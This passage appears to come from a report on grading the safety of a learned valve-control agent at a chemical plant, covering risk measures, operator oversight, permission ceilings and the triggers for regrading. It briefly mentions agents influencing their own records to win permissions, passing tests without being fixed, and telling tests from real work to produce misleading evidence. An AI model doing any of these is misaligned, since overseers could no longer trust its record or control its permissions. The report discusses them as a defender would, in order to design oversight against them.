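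| Ventilation | 1,398 of 1,404 (99.6%) | 1 of 2,585 (0.04%) |

Most of the changes reduced the scrutiny a part received, although hundreds of parts turned out to matter more than their design class suggested. Finland also checks its design classes against a risk model, but generally uses the results only to raise a class.

If the engineers calculate risk achievement worth for the chemical plant's operators, the value falls as the operators get worse at stopping dangerous settings. With the operators as measured, 4.1 dangerous settings reach the valve each year. If they approved everything, 5 would, so their risk achievement worth is 5 ÷ 4.1, or about 1.2. If they stopped 99%, as they do on paper, it would be 5 ÷ 0.05, or 100. A low value can therefore mean either that the plant doesn't need a safeguard or that the safeguard has almost stopped working. Fussell-Vesely importance distinguishes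 these cases. Every dangerous setting that gets through involves an operator's failure to stop it, so the operators score 1, far above NEI's limit, and the engineers would know to look at them more closely.

The regulator's advisers had doubts about the measures before the rule existed. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a group of components may matter even if none of them matters alone, and that an incomplete risk model distorts every score. The thresholds were also somewhat arbitrary, and nobody knew how the choice affected the risk of reactor core damage. The committee wanted the expert panels to see how the results changed under other assumptions and methods. That advice matters even more for a learned agent, because a plant's risk model may entirely omit what the agent could do.

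The rule may soon change. According to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC's slides from a public meeting in August, the agency has proposed amendments to 50.69 and other sections as part of a package on nuclear fuel, and expected to publish the final version in December.

### The operator's share of the decision

Planting errors takes months. An engineer who has only a log of what the agent proposed and what the operators did could start with a measure from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It estimates how much of a system's output comes from the person:

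human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the system's final action and Y is the automation's recommendation. H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. H(Z|Y) is the unpredictability left in the final action once the recommendation is known, and Douer and Meyer attribute it to the person.

Suppose the valve agent recommends opening the valve half the time and closing it half the time. If operators follow 90% of both kinds of recommendation, their share of the influence is 47%. At 99% it falls to 8%, and at 100% it is 0, even if they have to press a button to confirm each action.

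Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets and needs a person to make the final decision. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the automation is and has some independent information. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share dropped below 20%. When their abilities were equal, the share was 40% to 60% if both were good and 60% to 80% if both were poor. The results were the same whether the weapon waited for approval or fired unless the operator objected, because the model ignores time. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a human in the loop can be misleading.

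A small share doesn't prove that the operator is careless, because relying on a better judge is often sensible. Operators can also have a large share without making the plant safer. If they ignored the agent and tossed a coin, their share would be 100%. Operators who rejected every setting above 14 bar and approved the rest might be an excellent safeguard, but their share would be 0 because anyone who knew the proposal could predict the result. The measure also covers all decisions, so five dangerous proposals a year would hardly affect it. It can show that confirmation has become a formality, but planted errors are still needed to find out what happens to the dangerous proposals.

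Asking people is no substitute for either method. In experiments for *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer found that people's sense of their own responsibility did not depend mainly on how much they had contributed. Outsiders' judgements vary with the roles of those involved. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) read about a person and an AI system that together hacked bank accounts. When one simply carried out the other's instruction, participants held the person more responsible, whether the person had given the instruction or followed it. When the one who did the hacking had chosen that method independently, participants blamed the one who did it, whether person or AI.

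### When a score counts as a decision

Courts have also had to decide whether an adviser is really in control. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. SCHUFA sends a score to a bank, which decides whether to lend. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the parties disagreed about whether a score could be a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22 to apply or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

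The EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score from SCHUFA led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court worried that both companies could otherwise escape the law, because SCHUFA would only be preparing a decision and the bank's decision would not be automated.

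The same reasoning would count against the plant's managers if they called the valve agent an adviser because an operator types in its number. But the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave and did not set a numerical test. A high refusal rate can also overstate the score's influence, because the bank might have refused many of the same applicants anyway. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, but would have refused 60% of them based on their bank statements alone. The score's influence is then 0.35, the difference between the two rates. An engineer would want the 60% figure before deciding how much control the score has, although the judges did not need it to close a loophole.

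### Harms that cancel out, and backup causes

An agent with an influence of 0 can still cause considerable harm. Suppose the pressure passes its limit in 20 of 1,000 upsets with operators alone, and also in 20 of 1,000 with the agent. If these are the same 20 upsets, the agent has changed nothing, but if they are all different, it has prevented 20 dangerous events and caused 20 others. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues (2022) propose a measure that distinguishes these cases. It compares each outcome with what would have happened under a default action and counts only the cases that turned out worse, so benefits elsewhere don't cancel them. By this measure, the agent's harm in the second case is 20 in 1,000.

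The engineers can't tell from the totals alone which case the plant is in. To find out, they need to run the same upset with and without the agent. A simulator can repeat the physics exactly, but an operator who has already seen an upset may respond differently the second time. The engineers could instead give the same set of upsets to two groups of operators, one with the agent and one without, to see whether the accidents tend to happen in different places.

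Backup causes create a different problem. Suppose the agent opens the feed valve too far, and a faulty timer would have opened it just as far a minute later. The vessel bursts either way, so the agent's influence is 0 even though it opened the valve. Philosophers of causation disagree about such cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm by what actually caused the outcome, so an event can count as harmful even if the results would have been just as bad without it. Richens and colleagues object that this approach can attribute harm to someone who merely failed to help.

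The engineers can grade the plant's agent without settling that debate. They can run the trial once with the timer working as it does now and once with it disconnected. If the agent's influence over a dangerous setting rises from 0 to 0.80, they should use the higher number, because someone will eventually repair the timer's fault and the agent's control will then be apparent.

### Several agents and slow damage

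When several agents contribute to an outcome, their separate influences need not add up to their combined influence. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. Braking would fail to stop the first vehicle 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. If both braked, the chance of a crash would be 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

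Suppose neither brakes. Had only the first vehicle braked, the chance of a crash would have dropped from 1 to 0.2, so its influence is 0.8. By the same method, the second vehicle's influence is 0.4. These add up to 1.2, although braking by both could have reduced the risk by only 0.88. Mu and Najib divide the 0.88 with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages the difference each vehicle makes when the other brakes and when the other doesn't:

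- first vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle has the larger share because it was more likely to be able to stop. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility after a crash, but a grade helps an engineer decide how thoroughly to examine the vehicle. For that purpose, the engineer should use 0.8, which is the risk that the first vehicle's failure to brake adds when the other vehicle doesn't brake either. The 0.64 figure understates this risk because it assigns part of the responsibility to the other vehicle.

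Simple influence fails as a measure when either of two agents could cause the mishap alone. If the feed agent and a heater agent each do enough to push the pressure past the limit, removing either one would not prevent the mishap, so each has an influence of 0. An older measure, which Douer and Meyer describe, gives each agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action made a difference. Here N is 1, so each gets a half. Douer and Meyer rejected this measure for designing systems because it needs a known set of actions and a known outcome. Before an accident, the engineers can learn more by testing the two agents as a pair, with a baseline in which both valves go to their safe settings.

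Slow damage is hard to measure for a similar reason. Every change in pressure strains the vessel a little. If each of the agent's 43,800 proposals a year adds one in ten million to the chance of a crack, no trial of a single proposal will detect it. Over a year, the proposals together add about 0.4%. If a crack would burst the vessel, that is far above the plant's limit of one burst in 10,000 years. The engineers should therefore compare a whole year of the agent's settings with a whole year of the previous controller's, and count pressure cycles instead of waiting for cracks. The accuracy of this method depends on how well the metallurgists know how many cycles the steel can take.

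## How would a grade combine design and behaviour, and when would it change?

According to its design documents, the valve agent belongs in category 3 because an operator has to confirm each setting. But in the invented trial with planted errors, operators let through 82% of the dangerous errors. The engineers need a rule for cases where the documents and the behaviour disagree, and it has to work even when they have hardly tested the agent.

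### Four rules for combining the evidence

**Design alone** is the rule in MIL-STD-882E. The trial makes no difference to the grade unless someone uses it to correct the documents.

**Behaviour alone** means grading from tests and records of use, roughly as frontier AI companies do with their thresholds.

Under a **stricter-of-two rule**, the team works out both grades and uses whichever demands more work.

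Under an **asymmetric rule**, every function starts in category 1. A verified independent barrier can move it to a milder category, as far as the standard's definitions allow. Bad behaviour can make the grade stricter again, but good behaviour can never make it milder. The program that prints the holiday rota would soon leave category 1, because an inspector can quickly confirm that nothing connects it to the reactor.

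The stricter-of-two and asymmetric rules are original constructions, offered here for comparison. Neither comes from a standard.

| Rule | Testers have only 20 clean runs | Operators miss most planted errors | The supplier retrains a badly behaved agent, which then passes its tests | The plant fits a verified pressure trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design alone | No change | No change | No change | Milder, if the trip meets the definition |
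| Behaviour alone | Very mild or very strict | Stricter | Milder | No change, if the tests count proposals |
| Stricter of two | Never milder than the design grade | Stricter | Back to the design grade | No change while behaviour sets the grade |
| Asymmetric | No change | Stricter | No change | Milder, if the trip meets the definition |

Grading on behaviour alone works worst when there is little evidence. After zero failures in 20 runs, a team that uses the observed failure rate chooses a mild grade, while a team that uses the 95% upper bound has to allow for a failure rate of about 15% and chooses a very strict one. The stricter-of-two rule limits the damage, because a lucky run of tests can't make the final grade milder than the design grade. But if the design documents credit a barrier that doesn't work, the design grade is itself too mild, and 20 runs without a failure won't reveal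 the error.

The last two columns show why the asymmetric rule is better than the stricter-of-two rule. Retraining may have fixed the agent or only taught it to pass the tests, and it adds nothing to the plant that would stop a bad setting. The pressure trip works whether or not the agent has been fixed. Tests are also better at proving that an agent can fail than that it can't, so it makes sense to give a failure more weight than a pass.

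The asymmetric rule has drawbacks. A supplier that makes its agent much safer still faces the same scrutiny, and an agent whose harm no barrier can stop stays in category 1 permanently. A false alarm could also leave a grade too strict. If the engineers discover that a faulty simulator produced the bad result, they should withdraw the result and restore the earlier grade.

### A ceiling that good behaviour can't raise

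The closest precedent for the asymmetric rule concerns an agent's permissions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that keep learning after a user authorises them. The user sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions. Below that ceiling, permissions can shrink at any time but can grow only on evidence the user has specified. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

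Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if a monitor checks every protected action, correctly bounds what each action could do, and is beyond the agent's control. The proof is a chain in which each set of effects lies inside the next:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current permissions ⊆ ceiling

Suppose the plant lets the valve agent open the feed valve to 40%, with a ceiling of 60%. After a good year, the managers raise the limit to 50%. If the agent itself produced the evidence for that good year, Zhang and Zhang would still plan for 60%, because an agent that can influence its record can influence its permissions. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent can't supply, such as an independent evaluator or a new human signature.

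The plant could combine this with the asymmetric rule by grading the agent for the most freedom it could be given. Engineers would examine the function as if it could always open the valve to 60%. Good behaviour could then earn the agent more freedom, which would give suppliers a reason to improve their agents, but it would not reduce the scrutiny.

### ExxonMobil's separate levels for ability and permission

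Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, describe a scheme for agents at the company in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Each agent gets a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed level from A1 to A5. The capability level caps the allowed level, so a C3 agent can operate at A3 or below.

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Carry out single tasks that a person starts |
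| 2 | Help people make decisions | Give advice, while people do all the acting |
| 3 | Complete tasks that people define | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete work from a goal | Act within set limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation | Make decisions under policies that people set |

Reviewers assess the capability level, then ask whether the risk is acceptable at the proposed level of autonomy. If not, they reduce the autonomy. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the application.

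ExxonMobil has used the scheme on two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can break a broad request into steps and direct several smaller agents, each of which is only C3. It runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, using about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but is allowed only to give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

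The scheme has been tried in practice, but Zheng and colleagues report no error or incident rates that would show whether it made either system safer. They also report no tests to support the capability levels, which they justify by describing how each system works, so both levels are in effect based on design.

The cap prevents managers from giving an agent a job it can't do, but it gives little protection against an agent that can do more than its job requires. If reviewers underrate such an agent, the cap reduces what it is permitted to do, but the agent may still be able to get round the restriction. Reviewers setting a safety grade have to treat extra ability as a possible reason for stronger barriers.

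Zheng and colleagues list commands to an industrial chemical process among the actions that people can't reverse. Their treatment of the well system suggests that they would limit the valve agent to giving advice. They argue that, at A2, a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation. The plant would have to test that claim, because its operators might copy the agent's number as readily as they press its button.

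### Permissions that depend on current evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that keeps recalculating what an agent may do:

1. It checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to present conditions.
2. Evidence that passes both checks can support a claim, such as "the agent is reliable near the pressure limit".
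3. The organisation's policy turns the supported claims into permissions, within a ceiling that a responsible person has set.
4. If the permissions change, they get a new version number, and the software rejects any action approved under an old one.

Suppose the plant switches the reactor to a raw material that reacts faster. The agent's old test results are still valid, but they no longer apply because they describe a slower reaction. Without applicable evidence to support the claim, the agent loses permission to propose settings near the limit, even though nobody has changed the agent. If an operator confirmed a setting just before the switch and it hasn't yet taken effect, the software blocks it.

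Shajari built a prototype for a trading agent and tested it with a simulated broker. When the market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it could only propose orders for simulated trading. It regained its permissions when the market returned to conditions that the evidence covered. Changing a dashboard's colour theme didn't affect the permissions, as intended. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live after the same loss of evidence, with a limit of $5,000. The permissions therefore depend on both the evidence and how much risk someone decides to accept.

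Shajari has not tried the system with real money or machinery. The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they don't show whether a monitor would notice the change in time. They also left out tightening permissions after an agent behaves badly and extending them step by step as it proves itself, both of which matter for a behavioural grade. Shajari acknowledges that an agent that can tell tests from real work could produce evidence that is valid and applicable but misleading.

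### Regrading the valve agent

Under the asymmetric rule, the valve agent starts in category 1. Suppose the plant has a pressure trip with its own sensor, and the engineers have confirmed that the trip cuts the feed in time and that the agent can't change the trip's setting. The trip is then the independent safety mechanism that category 2 requires.

Category 3 needs more than one working safeguard, and the engineers can't count the operators as one because they stop only 18% of dangerous proposals. The agent therefore moves from category 3 to category 2. Without the trip, it would be in category 1.

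A death is possible, so both categories lead to index 1. The trip makes a burst far less likely but doesn't reduce the engineers' work.

Index 1 again requires the code analysis that a team probably can't complete for a neural network. The engineers can't test every possible input instead. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that such testing is impossible for some machine-learning designs, and that for the rest it takes so much computing time that even small systems are almost impossible to analyse.

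### Four ways out of index 1

| Way out | What the plant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add barriers | A conventional controller checks and completes each command, backed by the trip and a large enough relief valve | Category 3, index 2, no code analysis |
| Cut permissions | A mechanical stop keeps the feed too low to burst the vessel | Worst mishap becomes marginal; index 3 at most |
| Accept substitute evidence | Simulations, planted errors and monitoring take the place of code analysis | Still index 1, with an approved exception |
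| Do not deploy | The previous controller stays in charge | No learned function to grade |

**Adding barriers** moves the agent out of index 1 only if the plant meets the whole definition of category 3. The team's safety authority would have to agree that a conventional controller counts as a "control entity". The controller must also be able to refuse a dangerous setting, since a device that passes on every command would protect the plant no better than an inattentive operator.

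**Cutting permissions** reduces the severity of the mishap. Suppose that with the mechanical stop in place, the worst the agent can do is spoil a batch worth $300,000. That is a marginal mishap, so the index is 3 even in category 1. The plant loses some output, and the engineers have to check that the agent can't burst the vessel another way, such as by heating it.

Both remedies fit the standard's order of preference. The Department of Defense wants teams to eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise, they should change the design, then add engineered safety features, then warnings, and only then rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. It advises against using only this last group when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. Requiring an operator to confirm each setting is mostly a procedure, so it belongs mostly in that group.

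**Substitute evidence** already has some official support. The USAF's 2022 airworthiness advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, acknowledges that learned functions typically don't meet all the usual expectations for software verification. It says aircraft programmes may need special architectures and their own ways of showing compliance, and should consult the service's experts early. At about the same time, Nagy was leading a joint effort to set standards for how rigorously teams should develop AI systems.

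A failure rate from tests may be hard to get accepted as a substitute for code analysis. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes a warning in DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, that engineers can't quantify the likelihood of software errors the way they can for random hardware failures. Tests also miss some of the rare faults that code analysis can find. A plant that accepts substitute evidence should keep the missing analysis on record as a high risk, so that whoever approves the agent knows about it.

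A plant may lose less by not deploying an agent than its managers expect. In the earlier invented comparison, the previous controller was slightly safer than the agent, so the plant would give up only some efficiency by keeping that controller.

The plant should try cutting permissions and adding barriers before it considers substitute evidence, because those changes protect people even if the engineers have misunderstood the agent. If neither is practical and the substitute evidence is weak, the plant shouldn't deploy the agent.

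### What should reopen a grade?

The Department of Defense already expects programmes to watch for changes in software, hardware, interfaces, users and missions throughout a system's life. For a learned agent, the list needs more detail:

| Change | Example at the plant | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The office agent gets a network scanner | Which systems it can now reach |
| Permissions | The valve agent may move the valve without confirmation | Whether the barriers still have time to act |
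| Model or memory | The supplier updates the model, or the agent saves a note that it later treats as an instruction | Ability and propensity |
| Workload | Proposals rise from 40 to 120 a shift | How many planted errors the operators catch |
| Task or conditions | The agent starts up the reactor as well as keeping it steady | Whether the old tests still apply |
| Barrier | A technician changes the trip setting | Whether the trip still protects the vessel |
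| Incident | The pressure trip stops a bad setting | Whether the grade missed a hazard or a cause |

Zhang and Zhang point out that an agent's task can change when nothing else does. A coding agent that moves from testing software to releasing it can do more damage with the same model and tools. The valve agent could also do more damage when it moves from steady running to start-up.

Reviewing every change would be too much work for the engineers. Shajari's dashboard test suggests they could instead write down what each piece of evidence assumes and reopen the grade only when an assumption may have failed. Someone will eventually leave an assumption off the list, so the plant should also review the grade on fixed dates.

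Incidents can trigger a review only if people report them. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a House Armed Services subcommittee's proposal for the US military to report, track and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The proposal included protection for people who disclose problems but left most other details vague.

The plant should restrict the agent as soon as a serious trigger occurs, without waiting for the review. It needs a tested controller ready to take over, because switching the agent off during an upset could be more dangerous than leaving it on. It also has to guard against false triggers. Shajari warns that an attacker could disrupt work by repeatedly producing evidence that makes an agent lose its authority.

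### Who should decide?

Under the defence standard, a user representative must agree to serious and high risks, and must be equivalent in rank to the official who accepts them. For events before a system enters service, such as tests, the representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people and equipment at risk.

The plant could copy this arrangement. A safety engineer who doesn't report to the production manager would propose the grade, and the plant's director would accept the remaining risk. The head of the operators, whose staff work beside the vessel, would have to agree. The supplier would provide evidence but have no vote. The agent's logs could count as evidence if something the agent doesn't control had recorded them.

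Restricting the agent should be much easier than giving it more freedom. Any shift supervisor should be able to take it offline immediately, but a milder grade or a higher ceiling should need all three people.

### Would shifting grades upset contracts and certificates?

A supplier that has priced a job at index 2 has good reason to object if a trial moves the job to the stricter index 1, because the change could require work that nobody has agreed to pay for. When a contract requires MIL-STD-882E, the grading tables apply automatically, but the standard's numbered tasks, which cover management, analysis, evaluation and verification, bind the contractor only if the contract names them.

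The parties can settle most of this in the contract by agreeing on what triggers a review, the price of the extra analysis and who pays for it. The customer should pay when the supplier reports a problem promptly, because a supplier that has to pay for every problem it finds will be less inclined to look. The parties can also base the original price of the work on the strictest grade the agent is likely to receive.

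The standard already allows some room for a grade to change, since one system may need several risk assessments and acceptances during its life. If a contract never specified the index 1 tasks, the programme manager faces an awkward decision about a high risk, but keeping a grade known to be wrong would only hide that risk.

Certification can follow the same approach. A certificate that covers the agent's ceiling stays valid while the agent's permissions change below that ceiling. A new tool or a faulty barrier would still invalidate the certificate, as it would the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. A regulator could reduce the resulting disruption by approving a fallback in advance, such as returning control to the previous controller.

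### Will operators behave well only while someone measures them?

Operators may check more carefully during a trial than they usually do, and the asymmetric rule is vulnerable to this because they can count as a barrier once they pass. If they return to habit after a week of testing, the plant will have a milder grade without a working safeguard.

The plant can keep measuring how well operators catch errors by inserting occasional deliberate errors for as long as the agent is in use, with an interlock to block them. Operators then have a reason to check every proposal, because they never know which are real. Managers should also count how many good proposals operators reject, since someone who rejects everything would catch every deliberate error but make the agent useless.

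Managers will get worse information if they use the results to punish individuals, because operators will then look for ways to spot the planted errors. Managers should treat a high miss rate mainly as a fault in the job, which may give operators too many proposals or too little independent information.

Even a very good result shouldn't carry much weight when a mistake could kill someone, because operators who catch 99% of planted errors this year may catch far fewer after a change of staff or a run of night shifts. For the valve agent, the plant should count the operators as a safeguard only in addition to the pressure trip and the relief valve.
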